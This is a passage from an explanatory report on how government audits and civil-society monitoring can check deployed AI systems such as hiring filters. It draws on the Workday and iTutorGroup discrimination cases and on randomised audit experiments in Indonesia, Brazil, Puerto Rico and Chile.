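# Government audits and civil society monitoring as checks on deployed AI systems

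## How a deployed AI system can be checked from outside

A deployed AI system is one already in use on real people or real tasks. Government auditors, private auditors and outsiders such as campaign groups, journalists and academics can all check such a system, but they differ in what they can see, what they can compel and who pays them. Governments faced a similar choice of checks in public works, health care and pollution control long before AI, and researchers in those fields have run experiments to test which checks change behaviour.

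### Who could find a fault in a hiring filter

Workday, an American company, sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. The company told a court that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* (Marbella, 2026) gives the company's figure of almost 1 million applications a day in 2024. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, extracts the skills from a job posting and an application and reports to the employer how well they match, on a scale from "strong" to "low". Employers can switch it off.

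Derek Mobley, an applicant over 40 who is African American and has a disability, sued Workday in 2023. He alleges that he submitted more than 100 applications to companies that use Workday's screening and was rejected every time, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Workday calls the claims false. The judge has allowed much of the case to proceed, but as The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules* notes, the plaintiffs still have to prove their claims.

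If a filter of this kind marks down older applicants, its maker is best placed to notice, because it holds the code and the scores. Workday says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, assessed such self-checks in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). It judged that firms' internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones and had more material to work with. It also warned that firms often keep the results private and may go easier on themselves than an outsider would.

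An auditor hired by the firm can see whatever the contract allows, but the contract may also limit what the auditor can publish and when. A regulator can demand records and go to court. For employment discrimination in the United States, the regulator is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which must choose which of a great many employers to investigate.

A rejected applicant knows only their own qualifications and results. Workday's lawyers have used this limitation, arguing that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, applicants cannot tell from an employer's response whether the software scored them at all. A journalist could collect hundreds of such stories, or send in pairs of invented applications that differ only in age. Even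 then, a recruiter may have made the final choice, so the test would measure the recruiter and software together.

### Audits, monitoring and kinds of auditor

An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria that ends in a finding. Monitoring is less structured and means watching over time, perhaps without ever issuing a verdict. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) add two conditions to the definition of an audit. The examiners must work separately from the people who engineered the system, and the audit must aim to hold someone accountable. Under this definition, a laboratory study of fairness that examines no particular product is not an audit.

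The usual labels for auditors describe their relation to the system. A first-party auditor belongs to the firm that makes or uses it. A second-party auditor is a business partner, such as an employer that tests a vendor's software before buying it. A third-party auditor is not a maker, user or business partner, but the firm it audits may still pay it, which causes much confusion. Birhane and colleagues instead call every auditor with a contract "internal", even an outside firm, and reserve "external" for those without one.

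A central audit is one that a government body with official powers carries out or orders. An outside watchdog is a campaign group, journalist or academic who examines a system without official powers or a contract with its owner. In grassroots monitoring, the people affected by a project or service check it themselves.

In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk based on a review of AI assessments in industry, academia and government, Bogen observes that people with no tie to a firm can raise concerns without fear of retaliation but often lack the access to look deeply. They may not even be able to tell whether the data they receive is accurate.

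### From detection to repair

A check helps the people harmed by a system only if five things happen. Someone must detect the harm, prove it, and report it to a body able to act. That body must then impose a sanction, and the firm must repair the system or compensate the people it wronged. If any step fails, the earlier steps may have no effect.

A case against iTutorGroup, which hired American tutors to teach English online to students in China, went through all five. An applicant gave her real date of birth and was immediately rejected. About a day later she applied again with identical details and a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview, according to HR Dive. She detected the rule with her second application and came close to proving it, because she had changed only the birth date. She couldn't see the code and could only send an input and see the result, which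 auditors call black-box access.

The matter then went to the regulator, the EEOC, which alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that the software had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants (EEOC, 2023). The agency first tried to settle out of court, then sued in May 2022. iTutorGroup denied the allegations but agreed in August 2023 to pay $365,000, less than $1,825 for each rejected applicant.

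*EEOC Settles Its First Discrimination Lawsuit Involving Artificial Intelligence Hiring Software* (Karasik, Maatman and Schaller, 2023) lists the settlement's remedies, including anti-discrimination policies, yearly training for hiring managers, and a right for the EEOC to inspect premises and records for five years. If the companies hire in the United States again, they must also notify and interview the people they allegedly turned away. The companies had already stopped hiring there, so the settlement money was the only remedy sure to reach anyone, and it came more than three years after the rejections of spring 2020.

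The software in this case asked for a birth date and applied a cut-off, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review, though many reporters called the case the first about AI discrimination in hiring. It was an easy case because anyone can detect a fixed rule like this by trying two birth dates. A system that scores skills may contain no such rule and still pass older applicants less often, because something else in their applications, such as the year of a degree, correlates with age. American law calls this disparate impact, meaning that a practice looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others.

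Only totals can reveal that a hiring filter passes one group less often than another. Suppose a filter passes 200 of 1,000 younger applicants and 120 of 1,000 older ones. The pass rates are 20 per cent and 12 per cent, a ratio of 0.6. Auditors of hiring tools often use a four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and this filter would fail it. No single rejection letter would look odd, because the filter would have rejected 800 younger applicants as well as 880 older ones.

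Mobley's case has been at the proving step for years. To win on age, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice at issue, and show that it caused the disparity. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Workday now argues that for the overwhelming majority of them there is no evidence that its AI features scored them, and that the plaintiffs' own expert did not analyse age because the data the parties exchanged does not include it. These are one side's arguments, which the judge will hear on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued, but they show how a claim of this kind can fail because one field is missing from the data.

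Proving that a system has a problem does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Birhane and colleagues gathered 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by regulators, journalists, law firms, consultancies and civil society. They found that only some audits led to results such as a product recall, a redesign or a change in policy. In their account, an AI audit has four stages: identifying which harm to look for, setting a standard, measuring the system against it, and communicating the result. An auditor can complete all four without the system changing, because others must impose penalties and make repairs.

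### Police patrols and fire alarms

An overseer can look for harm itself or rely on the people harmed to report it. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) named these two approaches in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a study of how the US Congress oversees government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, the overseer inspects a sample of cases on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures for others to complain and acts when they do.

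McCubbins and Schwartz argued that what looked like neglect of oversight by Congress was a rational preference for alarms, meaning oversight prompted by complaints. Legislators often state a law's goals vaguely, so violations are hard to recognise until someone objects, according to Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of graduate students' notes on the article. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) adds that routine monitoring is dull work that wins few votes, while a scandal makes headlines. The theory does not explain everything Congress does, since its committees also carry out a great deal of routine oversight that no complaint prompted.

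Complaints require little work from the overseer and identify a particular victim, but they depend on that victim noticing the harm. The iTutorGroup applicant noticed because she was rejected instantly and thought to try again, whereas someone whom a scoring system ranked slightly too low in a long list would have nothing to report. People with time, confidence and a lawyer are also more likely to complain, so a system that draws no complaints may be harmless or may have victims who do not complain.

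Proactive inspections can find harms that nobody has noticed, provided that the inspector is looking for the right thing. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools and prescribes a specific measure of bias. Bogen considers such a law good for comparing organisations but poor at finding new forms of discrimination.

### When checking makes a firm comply

Most of the value of a check lies in what firms do because they expect it. A simple condition captures this. A firm that cares only about money will obey a rule when

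p × q × S > G

where p is the chance of an audit, q the chance that an audit yields usable proof, S the penalty and G the gain from breaking the rule. The left-hand side is the penalty that the firm should expect on average.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Let a firm gain $1 million by breaking a rule, let the penalty be $5 million, and let an audit produce usable proof half the time. If the chance of an audit is 0.04, the expected penalty is 0.04 × 0.5 × $5 million, or $100,000. That is a tenth of the gain, and the firm breaks the rule. If an audit is certain, the expected penalty rises to $2.5 million and the firm complies. The switch comes at an audit chance of 0.4. (The step from 4 per cent to certainty is also the one that a road-building experiment in Indonesia tried out with real audits.)

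A government that could not afford more audits might raise the penalty instead, but with p at 0.04 the penalty would have to exceed $50 million. More audits are also not enough if the audits are poor. If every firm is audited but only one audit in ten finds proof, the expected penalty is $500,000 and breaking the rule pays again. For AI systems, q is probably the bigger concern, because an auditor who cannot get the data, does not understand the model or does not want to upset a client lowers q no matter how often audits take place.

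The same formula applies to fire alarms, meaning complaints. A patrol that picks firms at random gives honest and dishonest firms the same probability p of being checked. Complaints raise p mainly for firms that do harm, so they are an efficient deterrent as long as people can see the harm.

The condition assumes that the firm knows what it is doing, but a company may not know that its filter disadvantages anyone. In that case, the penalty has to deter the firm from skipping tests, and G is the money saved by not testing. The condition also assumes that a penalty automatically follows proof. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reported that an internal memo in September 2025 instructed EEOC staff to close, with limited exceptions, all pending charges that rested solely on unintentional discrimination. Workers could still sue within 90 days of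 receiving a letter from the agency. A change like that lowers the expected penalty for a firm whose software has a disparate impact, even though the statute has not changed.

### How to read the experiments

It is hard to tell whether audits work by comparing audited firms with unaudited ones, because regulators tend to audit firms they already suspect. The audited group may therefore look worse even if every audit did some good. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning some units (villages, clinics, factories) to a treatment group, which receives the measure, and the rest to a control group, which does not. With enough units, the two groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them is evidence of the measure's effect.

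Results usually come in percentage points, the plain difference between two percentages. If 30 per cent of supplies go missing in the control group and 24 per cent in the treatment group, the fall is 6 percentage points, which is also a fall of 20 per cent, since 6 is a fifth of 30. Luck of the draw can produce a gap too, and the p-value measures how easily. A p-value of 0.03 means that if the measure had no effect at all, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 3 times in 100. Researchers commonly treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant. A high p-value does not show that a measure failed, because a small trial can miss a real effect. (The p-value has nothing to do with the p in the deterrence condition.)

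The main experiments on audits and grassroots monitoring come from road building, health care and pollution control, and none involved AI. They are still informative because they dealt with the same problem, in which an official, clinic or factory knew more than the overseer and could gain by hiding it. The researchers changed who did the checking, how likely a check was or who paid for it. The size of an effect on village roads is a poor guide to its size for hiring software, but the reasons for the effect may carry over better. One difference that matters throughout is that an AI system's faults are harder to observe. An engineer can dig up a road and measure what is in it, and a villager can see the potholes, but a rejected job applicant sees only a form letter.

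## Central audits in the Indonesian road experiment and later trials

In September 2003 hundreds of villages on the Indonesian island of Java were preparing to surface a dirt road with public money. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, used 608 of them to test whether the threat of a central audit reduces theft. (The same experiment also tried out monitoring by villagers, with invitations to meetings and anonymous comment forms.)

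### How the experiment assigned audits

The money came from a national programme funded by a World Bank loan. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its ordinary annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the sand, rocks and gravel, hired labourers and built the road without a contractor. The team could steal by agreeing with a supplier to write a receipt for more rock than arrived, or by billing the project for work that neighbours had done for free.

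The government's audit agency, BPKP, normally audited about 4 per cent of these projects. Olken raised that to essentially 100 per cent in 283 villages and left the other 325 as a control group. The study randomized whole subdistricts because officials within a subdistrict talk to each other, and a village next to an audited one might fear an audit too. This helped keep that fear from affecting the control group but made the estimates somewhat less precise. Villages in the same subdistrict resemble each other, so 608 villages in 156 subdistricts provide less information than 608 unrelated ones.

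Villages heard about the audit at a public meeting after they had settled the road's design and budget but before anyone had bought materials, so the news could affect how they spent the money but not what they planned to build. A letter from BPKP followed about two months later. To show that the threat was real, auditors visited one village in each treated subdistrict during construction. After the roads were finished, they visited all 283 villages and read their findings aloud at open meetings. Officials who had stolen risked public shame, the loss of future grants and, in theory, prosecution.

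### Measuring theft from a road

Olken needed a second estimate of what each road had cost, because the village team had to account for every rupiah it received and its accounts alone could not reveal theft. Engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points along the road and measured the sand, rock and gravel in them. Multiplying by the road's length and width gave the total quantities. Surveyors collected three to five prices for each material, and Olken used the median. The surveyors took prices only from outside the village and did not mention the road programme until the end of the interview, so that a supplier who had colluded with the team had little chance to cover for it. Workers told the surveyors what the project had paid them and which tasks they had done unpaid.

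Some material disappears even from an honestly built road. Sand blows off trucks, and an engineer may not scoop all of it out of a hole. To measure these losses, Olken's team built four 60-metre test roads, recorded the quantities of material used, and later had engineers estimate them in the usual way. The team had used 1.2 cubic metres of rock for every cubic metre the engineers found. For gravel the ratio was 1.75, apparently because some of it slips between the rocks and is counted as sand. Olken corrected the estimates for these losses so that a road with no theft would score zero. If the corrections were too small, the figures overstate theft everywhere, but the gap between treatment and control villages should change little.

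The measure of missing expenditures is

ln(reported cost) − ln(estimated cost)

which is close to a percentage when the gap is small. If a village reports $8,000 and the engineers estimate $6,000, the measure is ln(8,000 / 6,000), or 0.29, and Olken would call this 29 per cent missing. The missing $2,000 is really 25 per cent of what the village reported, so the percentages run slightly high.

### What the threat of an audit did

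In control villages 27.7 per cent of the money for roads was missing, against 19.2 per cent in villages that expected an audit. When Olken included ancillary works such as culverts and retaining walls, the figures were 29.1 and 19.9 per cent. The estimated effect depends somewhat on the method:

| Fall in missing expenditures, in percentage points (p-value) | Roads only | Roads and ancillary works |
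|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 8.5 (0.058) | 9.1 (0.034) |
| Adjusted for the team of engineers that took the measurements | 7.6 (0.039) | 8.6 (0.022) |
| Comparing villages only within the same stratum | 4.8 (0.123) | 9.0 (0.008) |

The 4.8-point figure is lower because it excludes some villages. Before the draw, Olken had sorted the subdistricts into 50 strata, or groups, by district and by years in the programme. Villages can be compared within a stratum only if it contains both audited and unaudited ones. But the draw took place before anyone knew which villages would build roads, and the engineers' data later proved unusable for some that did. As a result, 13 of the 50 strata had only audited or only unaudited villages for the roads-only measure and dropped out. When Olken removed those 13 strata and made no other adjustment, the result was similar, so the adjustment itself does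 not explain the lower figure.

Olken concludes that audits cut missing expenditures by about 8 percentage points, or roughly 30 per cent of the control level. The measure that includes ancillary works supports this well, and better than the measure for roads alone, because it covers 538 villages instead of 477 and its estimate barely changes from one method to another.

The timing shows that the effect came from the threat of an audit. The engineers measured the roads between May and August 2004, and the auditors' main round of visits came in September. Auditors had therefore not yet visited most treated villages when the engineers arrived, and the few they had visited during construction did not differ significantly from the rest.

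Olken also tested explanations other than reduced corruption. The audit threat does not appear to have simply led villages to choose better builders, since that should also have improved the aspects of quality that cost little, such as surface compaction, and these did not improve. Relative to the original budgets, the gap between reported and actual spending narrowed because actual spending rose, not because reported spending fell. This suggests that tidier bookkeeping was not the cause, although the result was not statistically significant.

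The thieves had already adapted to what auditors can easily check. Even in control villages, reported prices matched market prices almost exactly, and all the missing money came from overstated quantities. Anyone can ask the price of a truckload of gravel, but checking how many truckloads went into a road requires digging it up.

### Why a fifth of the money still went missing

Even villages that were certain of an audit could not account for about 19 per cent of their road money. Bribery was an obvious possible explanation, so Olken had the engineers fill in the same checklist as the auditors and found that the two sets of scores agreed to a meaningful extent. Villages with better administration marks from the auditors had less money missing, by 5.5 percentage points for each standard deviation (a typical difference between villages) in those marks. However, the auditors' marks for the physical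 road were not clearly related to missing money.

The larger problem was proving theft. The auditors reported at least one finding in 90 per cent of villages, but most findings concerned procedure. Half of the villages had not kept the daily expenditure ledger properly, 38 per cent had broken procurement rules, and 17 per cent lacked receipts. One village had no receipt for 300 sacks of cement. Someone might have stolen the money or lost the receipt, and a court would need to know which.

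Deterrence requires p × q × S > G. The experiment raised p, the chance of an audit, from 0.04 to 1. This increased the expected penalty 25-fold, but from a very low level, because q, the chance that an audit yields usable proof, stayed low. S, the penalty, was probably modest too, since village officials were rarely prosecuted.

If the size of the penalty matters, audits should work better on officials with more to lose. Olken (2005) tested this with village elections in *Monitoring Corruption*, the working-paper version of the study. Audits reduced missing expenditures by about 31 percentage points more in villages that would elect a head within two years than in other villages. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of almost 18 points, and is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The pattern still fits the theory, because the effect was strongest where the head had won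 the last election narrowly and disappeared when the next election was more than two years away. The journal version puts missing expenditures at about 6 per cent in audited villages with an election within two years.

### Jobs for the relatives of officials

BPKP's auditors examined the accounts and the construction site but did not check who got the jobs. Olken examined this with a survey of 3,386 households. On average, 30 per cent of households had a member who worked on the road for pay. Relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get this work in audited villages than in control villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely.

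This looks like substitution, where people who can no longer safely commit one abuse turn to another that nobody checks. A project head who fears an audit could also hire relatives for an honest reason, because they are trustworthy workers. But the project should then also have hired more people with many social ties in the village, who are similarly easy to hold to their word, and it did not. Officials' relatives were also more likely to hold the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken considers the evidence for nepotism suggestive but not conclusive.

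The engineers' measure does not count this abuse, because a relative who is paid and does the work leaves no gap in the accounts. The fall of 8 points may therefore overstate how much cleaner the projects became. Software audits could mislead in the same way. If a law requires a hiring tool to be audited only for bias by sex and race, it gives the tool's maker no reason to check for age bias, and the tool could pass the audit while treating older applicants unfairly.

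### Whether the audits paid for themselves

An audit cost $335 per village, plus $31 for the time villagers spent at the extra meetings. It reduced theft by an estimated $468.

In a fuller calculation, Olken adds $134 to the cost for the damage that taxes do to the economy, bringing the total to $500. He also counts the officials' loss of $468 as a cost to society, because they live in the village too and would have spent the money. The benefit is $1,213, almost all of it from a road that lasts longer. The net benefit is therefore 1,213 − 468 − 500, or $245 per village.

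This result depends heavily on the assumption that each dollar of stolen materials costs the village $3.41 in lost use of the road. The net benefit would vanish if the true figure were about $2.70. However, Olken suspected that a 25 or 50 per cent chance of an audit might achieve most of the reduction at a fraction of the cost.

### A smaller increase in risk: Brazil

An experiment in Brazil came close to testing that idea. From 2003 the federal audit agency, the CGU, chose municipalities by public lottery and sent teams to check how they had spent federal money. For *Audit risk and rent extraction* (2018), Zamboni and Litschig worked with the agency to vary the risk of an audit. In May 2009 a special lottery picked 120 municipalities, and the CGU wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of the 120 a year later. Each of these municipalities therefore faced a 25 per cent risk of an audit,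 compared with about 5 per cent a year for some 5,400 others.

The higher audit risk reduced corruption in procurement. In control municipalities, auditors found evidence of corruption in about 32 per cent of purchases, and the higher risk lowered this by about 15 percentage points. The share of audited money involved in corruption fell by about 10 percentage points from 18 per cent. This share counts the whole sum under inspection wherever auditors found a corrupt act, so it is not comparable with missing expenditures in Indonesia. Most of the improvement came in purchases where officials could limit who could bid. Open auctions had less corruption to begin with and changed little.

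The same rise in audit risk had no detectable effect on health care, although there was plenty to improve. About half of the households that auditors interviewed received visits from community health workers less often than the required once a month, and 63 per cent reported that the health post was not usually open when it should have been. The rise in risk also had no effect on a cash benefit for poor families, but most recipients were already following the rules.

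Zamboni and Litschig explain the contrast by what happens after detection. Procurement officials must document every step of a purchase, so an auditor can find proof in the file, and the penalties include fines and prison. If patients complain that a clinic was closed, its staff can deny it, and an auditor who arrives months later can't tell who is right. The worst penalty for staff is losing their job. Neighbours and local administrators can see how many children a family has, so cheating on the cash benefit was risky even without an audit. In the deterrence condition, p rose equally for all three activities, but q and S were high only in procurement.

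This account is plausible, but the experiment did not vary q or S, and the health results are imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 21 percentage points in missed monthly visits to a rise of 21. The procurement result is based on what the CGU's own auditors found, so officials who hid corruption better would also have appeared cleaner. In Indonesia, separate engineers measured the theft. Zamboni and Litschig also could not rule out that officials shifted corruption to money that the CGU does not audit, or delayed it until the audit risk fell again.

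The comparison between procurement and health care suggests that, for AI, record-keeping may matter as much as the number of audits. If a hiring filter stores each applicant's score and the reasons for it, an auditor can check those records much like a procurement file, but if it stores nothing, the auditor has only the conflicting accounts of the applicant and the company, as at the clinic.

### What remains after the auditors leave

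Olken measured the effect of an upcoming audit, while Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption*, studied the effects of past audits. They could do this because Brazil's lottery drew some municipalities more than once. Within each round of audits from 2006 to 2013, they compared municipalities that the CGU had audited before with municipalities facing their first audit. Because the lottery determined which municipalities had been audited before, the comparison is nearly as good as an experiment.

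Municipalities that had been audited before committed about 8 per cent fewer acts of corruption. Avis and colleagues estimate that 30 per cent of audited funds were diverted and that the average municipality received 15 million reais a year in federal money, so the reduction is worth about 355,000 reais a year per municipality. They found no effect on mismanagement, such as badly completed forms or poorly stored medicine.

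The 8 per cent reduction in Brazil is much smaller than the 30 per cent in Indonesia, but the two figures measure different effects. The Indonesian villages knew that auditors were coming, while a Brazilian mayor whose municipality had already been audited faced only the ordinary odds of another audit, about 1.3 per cent in any one lottery. The Brazilian figure is also probably too low, because news of audits reached the control group. Each audited neighbour reduced a municipality's own corruption by 7.5 per cent if the municipality had a local AM radio station and by 10.4 per cent if it had local television, but there was no such effect without local media.

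Audits also raised the chance that police would later mount an anti-corruption operation or that a mayor would be convicted by about 20 per cent, mostly in places that were the seat of a judicial district. Avis and colleagues built a mathematical model of mayors' choices and attributed 72 per cent of the fall in corruption to fear of these legal consequences, and only a small part to elections. That split depends on the model's assumptions. The finding differs in emphasis from Olken's result on village elections, but in both countries audits worked through a penalty imposed by someone other than the auditor.

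Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption*, studied senior bureaucrats in the same Brazilian audits and found that they kept their posts even when the evidence of corruption was strong, although the law provides for severe sanctions. Only management practices improved, and only in highly corrupt municipalities, where the improvement lasted four years.

### Audits that voters see coming: Puerto Rico

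Puerto Rico's audit office works through the island's 78 municipalities in an order that dates from the 1950s, so whether a report comes out shortly before or shortly after an election is largely a matter of chance. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) uses this to compare municipalities whose audits came out in time for voters to use them with those whose audits came too late.

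Timely audits reduced corruption by about 67 per cent in the short run. The difference had disappeared by the next round of audits, although mayors in municipalities with timely audits won re-election more often. Bobonis and colleagues argue that mayors gain a reputation from a good report and can then exploit it. On this account, audits help voters choose politicians who behave well when monitored rather than honest politicians.

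Puerto Rico's predictable audit schedule may explain why the effect faded there but partly survived in Brazil, where mayors never knew when the next lottery would come. It may also help explain why studies found opposite effects from audits of neighbouring municipalities. *Externalities in Politicians Malfeasance* (2023) estimated that reported corruption by mayors and vice mayors in Puerto Rico rose by 51 per cent where two-thirds of the neighbouring municipalities had a timely audit. In Brazil, news of an audit next door reduced corruption. Such news gave Brazilian mayors reason to think that audits were more likely than they had expected, while Puerto Rican mayors learned nothing new about the schedule. No study has tested this explanation directly.

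Effects can also fade because a scheme's administrators undermine it from within. Zamboni and Litschig give the example of an Indian trial by Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo (2008), in which a non-governmental organisation recorded whether nurses came to work. Absences fell at first, but after 18 months the scheme had become completely ineffective.

### When the checklist changes behaviour: Chile

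An audit can discourage the conduct it is meant to enforce. Chile's procurement law favours open auctions over direct contracts, in which officials simply choose a supplier. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, examined what public bodies did after the government audited them. They used a regression discontinuity, which compares bodies just above the cut-off for being audited with bodies just below it. The two groups should be almost identical except that only one was audited.

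After the audits, the audited bodies used fewer auctions. Fewer suppliers competed, and contracts went more often to small, local and incumbent firms. In their Cato Institute summary, *Can Audits Backfire*, the researchers say this shift went against the goals of the rules that the audits were supposed to uphold.

The checklist caused this because auditors checked each step, and an auction involves more steps than a direct contract. Auctions underwent more than twice as many checks as similar direct contracts, and auditors detected twice as many infractions in them.

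Suppose, for illustration, that auditors make 20 checks on an auction and 8 on a direct contract, and that an honest official has a 5 per cent chance of failing each check. Auditors will then find an average of one infraction per auction and 0.4 per direct contract, so even an honest official who wants a clean report will avoid auctions.

The audits in Chile pushed officials towards less competitive purchasing, and the Brazilian results suggest that this shift could be harmful, because corruption in Brazil was most common in purchases with restricted competition. A similar problem could arise in AI if a firm that documents its system thoroughly gives auditors more to criticise than a firm that documents little. Auditors could reduce the incentive by reporting infractions as a share of the checks they made, which would be 5 per cent for both kinds of contract in the invented example. They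 could also treat a missing record as a failed check.

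## Villagers as monitors in the same experiment

The villages in Olken's road experiment already had a procedure for checking their own officials. The programme paid out its money in instalments of 40, 40 and 20 per cent. Before drawing the second or third instalment, the village team had to explain its spending at an open meeting and get its account approved there. A final meeting reviewed the whole project. Alongside the audits, Olken tested whether these "accountability meetings" would reduce theft if more ordinary villagers took part.

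Grassroots monitoring was a popular idea at the time, and the World Bank had devoted its entire 2004 World Development Report to it. Villagers use the road and live near it, so they may care more about theft than an official from the capital would. But checking takes time and effort, and everyone benefits from a better road whether or not they helped to check, so each villager may leave the task to others (the free-rider problem). Powerful people may also take control of the meetings that are meant to check them (elite capture).

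### Invitations and anonymous comments

An average village had about 2,500 adults, but only 30 to 50 people usually came to a meeting, and most of them belonged to the village elite. The meetings were officially open to all, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without a formal invitation, which normally comes from the village head. A head could therefore fill the room with supporters.

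To weaken that control, Olken's team sent out large numbers of invitations in 199 villages. In another 202 villages it attached an anonymous comment form to each invitation, and 207 villages received neither. The team randomly assigned villages to these groups individually and separately from the audits, so each group contained both audited and unaudited villages.

Several days before each of the three meetings, each village in the two treatment groups received either 300 or 500 invitations, enough for about half of its households. In some villages schoolchildren took the invitations home, while in others the heads of hamlets and neighbourhood associations handed them out. Both the number of invitations and the method of distribution were chosen at random.

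The comment form was for people who feared retaliation if they spoke up. They could use it to rate the prices the project had paid, its financial management and the quality of construction, and to comment on the village team or anything else. Villagers put the unsigned form into a sealed box at a school or shop. Two days before the meeting, a member of the research team emptied the boxes, and at the meeting read out a summary and a sample of the written comments. Illiteracy was not a serious obstacle, since 89 per cent of adults could read and write.

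### Fuller meetings, little action

Invitations brought about 15 more people to each meeting, or roughly 40 per cent. Nearly all the newcomers were ordinary villagers, whose number rose from 16 to 29. Most of them only listened, and the number of people who spoke at each meeting rose by an average of 0.74, or just under 10 per cent. About 40 per cent of the extra speakers came from outside the elite. Sending 500 invitations instead of 300 brought in fewer than two extra people.

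Where villagers also received comment forms, attendance rose by only about 11 people, perhaps because some felt a written comment was enough. Villagers returned about 140 completed forms per meeting, which contained slightly more praise than criticism.

Both treatments raised the share of meetings that discussed a corruption-related problem by about 2.7 percentage points, an increase of half over the control villages. Only 3 per cent of meetings took serious action, which Olken defined as agreeing to replace a supplier or official, demand money back, start an investigation, or ask for help from district officials or an outside audit. Invitations alone did not change that figure, but adding comment forms raised it by 1.5 percentage points.

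Compared with invitations alone, the forms therefore led to more action but not to more discussion of corruption. Olken suggests that the forms helped villagers learn what their neighbours thought. When someone challenged the village team, others may have been unsure which side to take. Once they heard in the summary that many people shared the complaint, they could expect the challenge to succeed.

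Neither treatment clearly reduced theft. Missing expenditures on the main road items were 25.2 per cent in villages without either treatment, 23.0 per cent with invitations and 22.8 per cent with invitations and forms. The estimated fall was 1.5 to 3 percentage points, depending on the method, which is not distinguishable from zero. However, the data are also compatible with a fall of 8 or 9 points, as large as the effect of the audits, or with a small rise.

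By a rough calculation, the meetings' own decisions could not have reduced the missing money by much. The share of money missing was about 18 percentage points lower in villages that took serious action than in others, but comment forms raised the share of villages that took such action by only 3.8 percentage points. Even if the action caused the whole difference, the average fall would be 18 × 0.038, or about 0.7 percentage points. A larger effect would have required officials to steal less because they feared the meetings, and on average there was little sign of that.

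### Missing wages and missing gravel

The small overall effect conceals a large difference between wages and materials:

| Average share missing | Neither treatment | Invitations | Invitations and comment forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages of unskilled labourers | 36.9% | 18.0% | 26.7% |
| Sand, rocks and gravel | 20.9% | 22.1% | 18.0% |
| All main road items | 25.2% | 23.0% | 22.8% |

With invitations, missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the method, while missing materials did not fall. Materials made up 68 per cent of spending on the roads and unskilled labour only 20 per cent, so total missing spending barely changed.

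The fall in missing wages is less certain than its size suggests. Its p-value ranges from 0.024 to 0.098 across the three methods, and the effect is smaller and no longer significant when extreme villages get less weight. The fall with comment forms was 9 to 13 points and not significant, although Olken could not rule out that the two treatments had the same effect.

Olken explains that officials typically stole wages by billing the project for work that villagers had done unpaid. If this was discovered, the natural remedy was to pay those workers, so they had a personal reason to attend and complain, whereas nobody had a similar claim to the missing gravel.

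Suppose officials steal $100. If they take it from the wages of 20 labourers, each loses $5, in an area where people typically spent about $15 a month. If they take it from the gravel, the village loses road use worth $341, by the estimate in Olken's cost calculation, or about 14 cents for each of its 2,500 adults. Stealing gravel does more than three times as much harm, but no individual loses enough to make it worth quarrelling with the village head.

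Harm from an AI system can be spread out in the same way. A job applicant who learns that a faulty filter rejected them has a strong reason to complain, as an unpaid labourer does. A fault that costs each of a million users a few cents gives none of them much reason to investigate, even though the total loss is larger.

### Incentive or information

Another possible explanation is that villagers knew more about wages. A labourer knows whether the project paid them, but few people count truckloads of gravel. Olken offers two pieces of evidence that incentives mattered more.

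A household survey asked people how corrupt they thought the project was. Their answers were related to inflated prices for materials but not to missing wages. Olken argues from this that villagers, if anything, knew more about corruption in materials than in wages. But their answers were also unrelated to missing quantities of materials, and overstated quantities accounted for practically all the money that disappeared. Villagers may therefore have been unaware of most of the theft from the road itself, which weakens his argument considerably.

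The other piece of evidence concerns labourers from outside the village, who were not eligible to attend the meetings. Invitations reduced missing wages less where more of the workers were outsiders. This fits the idea that labourers came to fight for their own pay, but it also fits the rival explanation, because outsiders could not tell the meeting what they knew. Villages were also not randomly assigned to hire outsiders, and Olken calls the result speculative, so the evidence for the incentive explanation is suggestive at best.

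A later trial in Ethiopia found a similar pattern. *Internal versus top down monitoring in community resource management* describes how researchers randomly assigned different forms of oversight to groups of villagers who manage forests together. Monitoring from above, with punishment, raised members' income and consumption and reduced inequality. Monitoring by the members themselves had no effect on average, but it improved economic outcomes in groups for which the forest was an important source of livelihood. That last comparison is observational, since the researchers could not assign how much a group depended on its forest.

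Olken concludes that grassroots monitoring is better suited to things people receive individually, such as subsidised food, schooling or medical care. Professional auditors may be much more effective for shared goods such as roads.

### Who handed out the comment forms

Whether schools or neighbourhood heads handed out the forms was chosen at random, which allowed a test for elite capture. Schools reached what was in effect a random sample of villagers, while neighbourhood heads had ties to the village government and could choose who received the forms.

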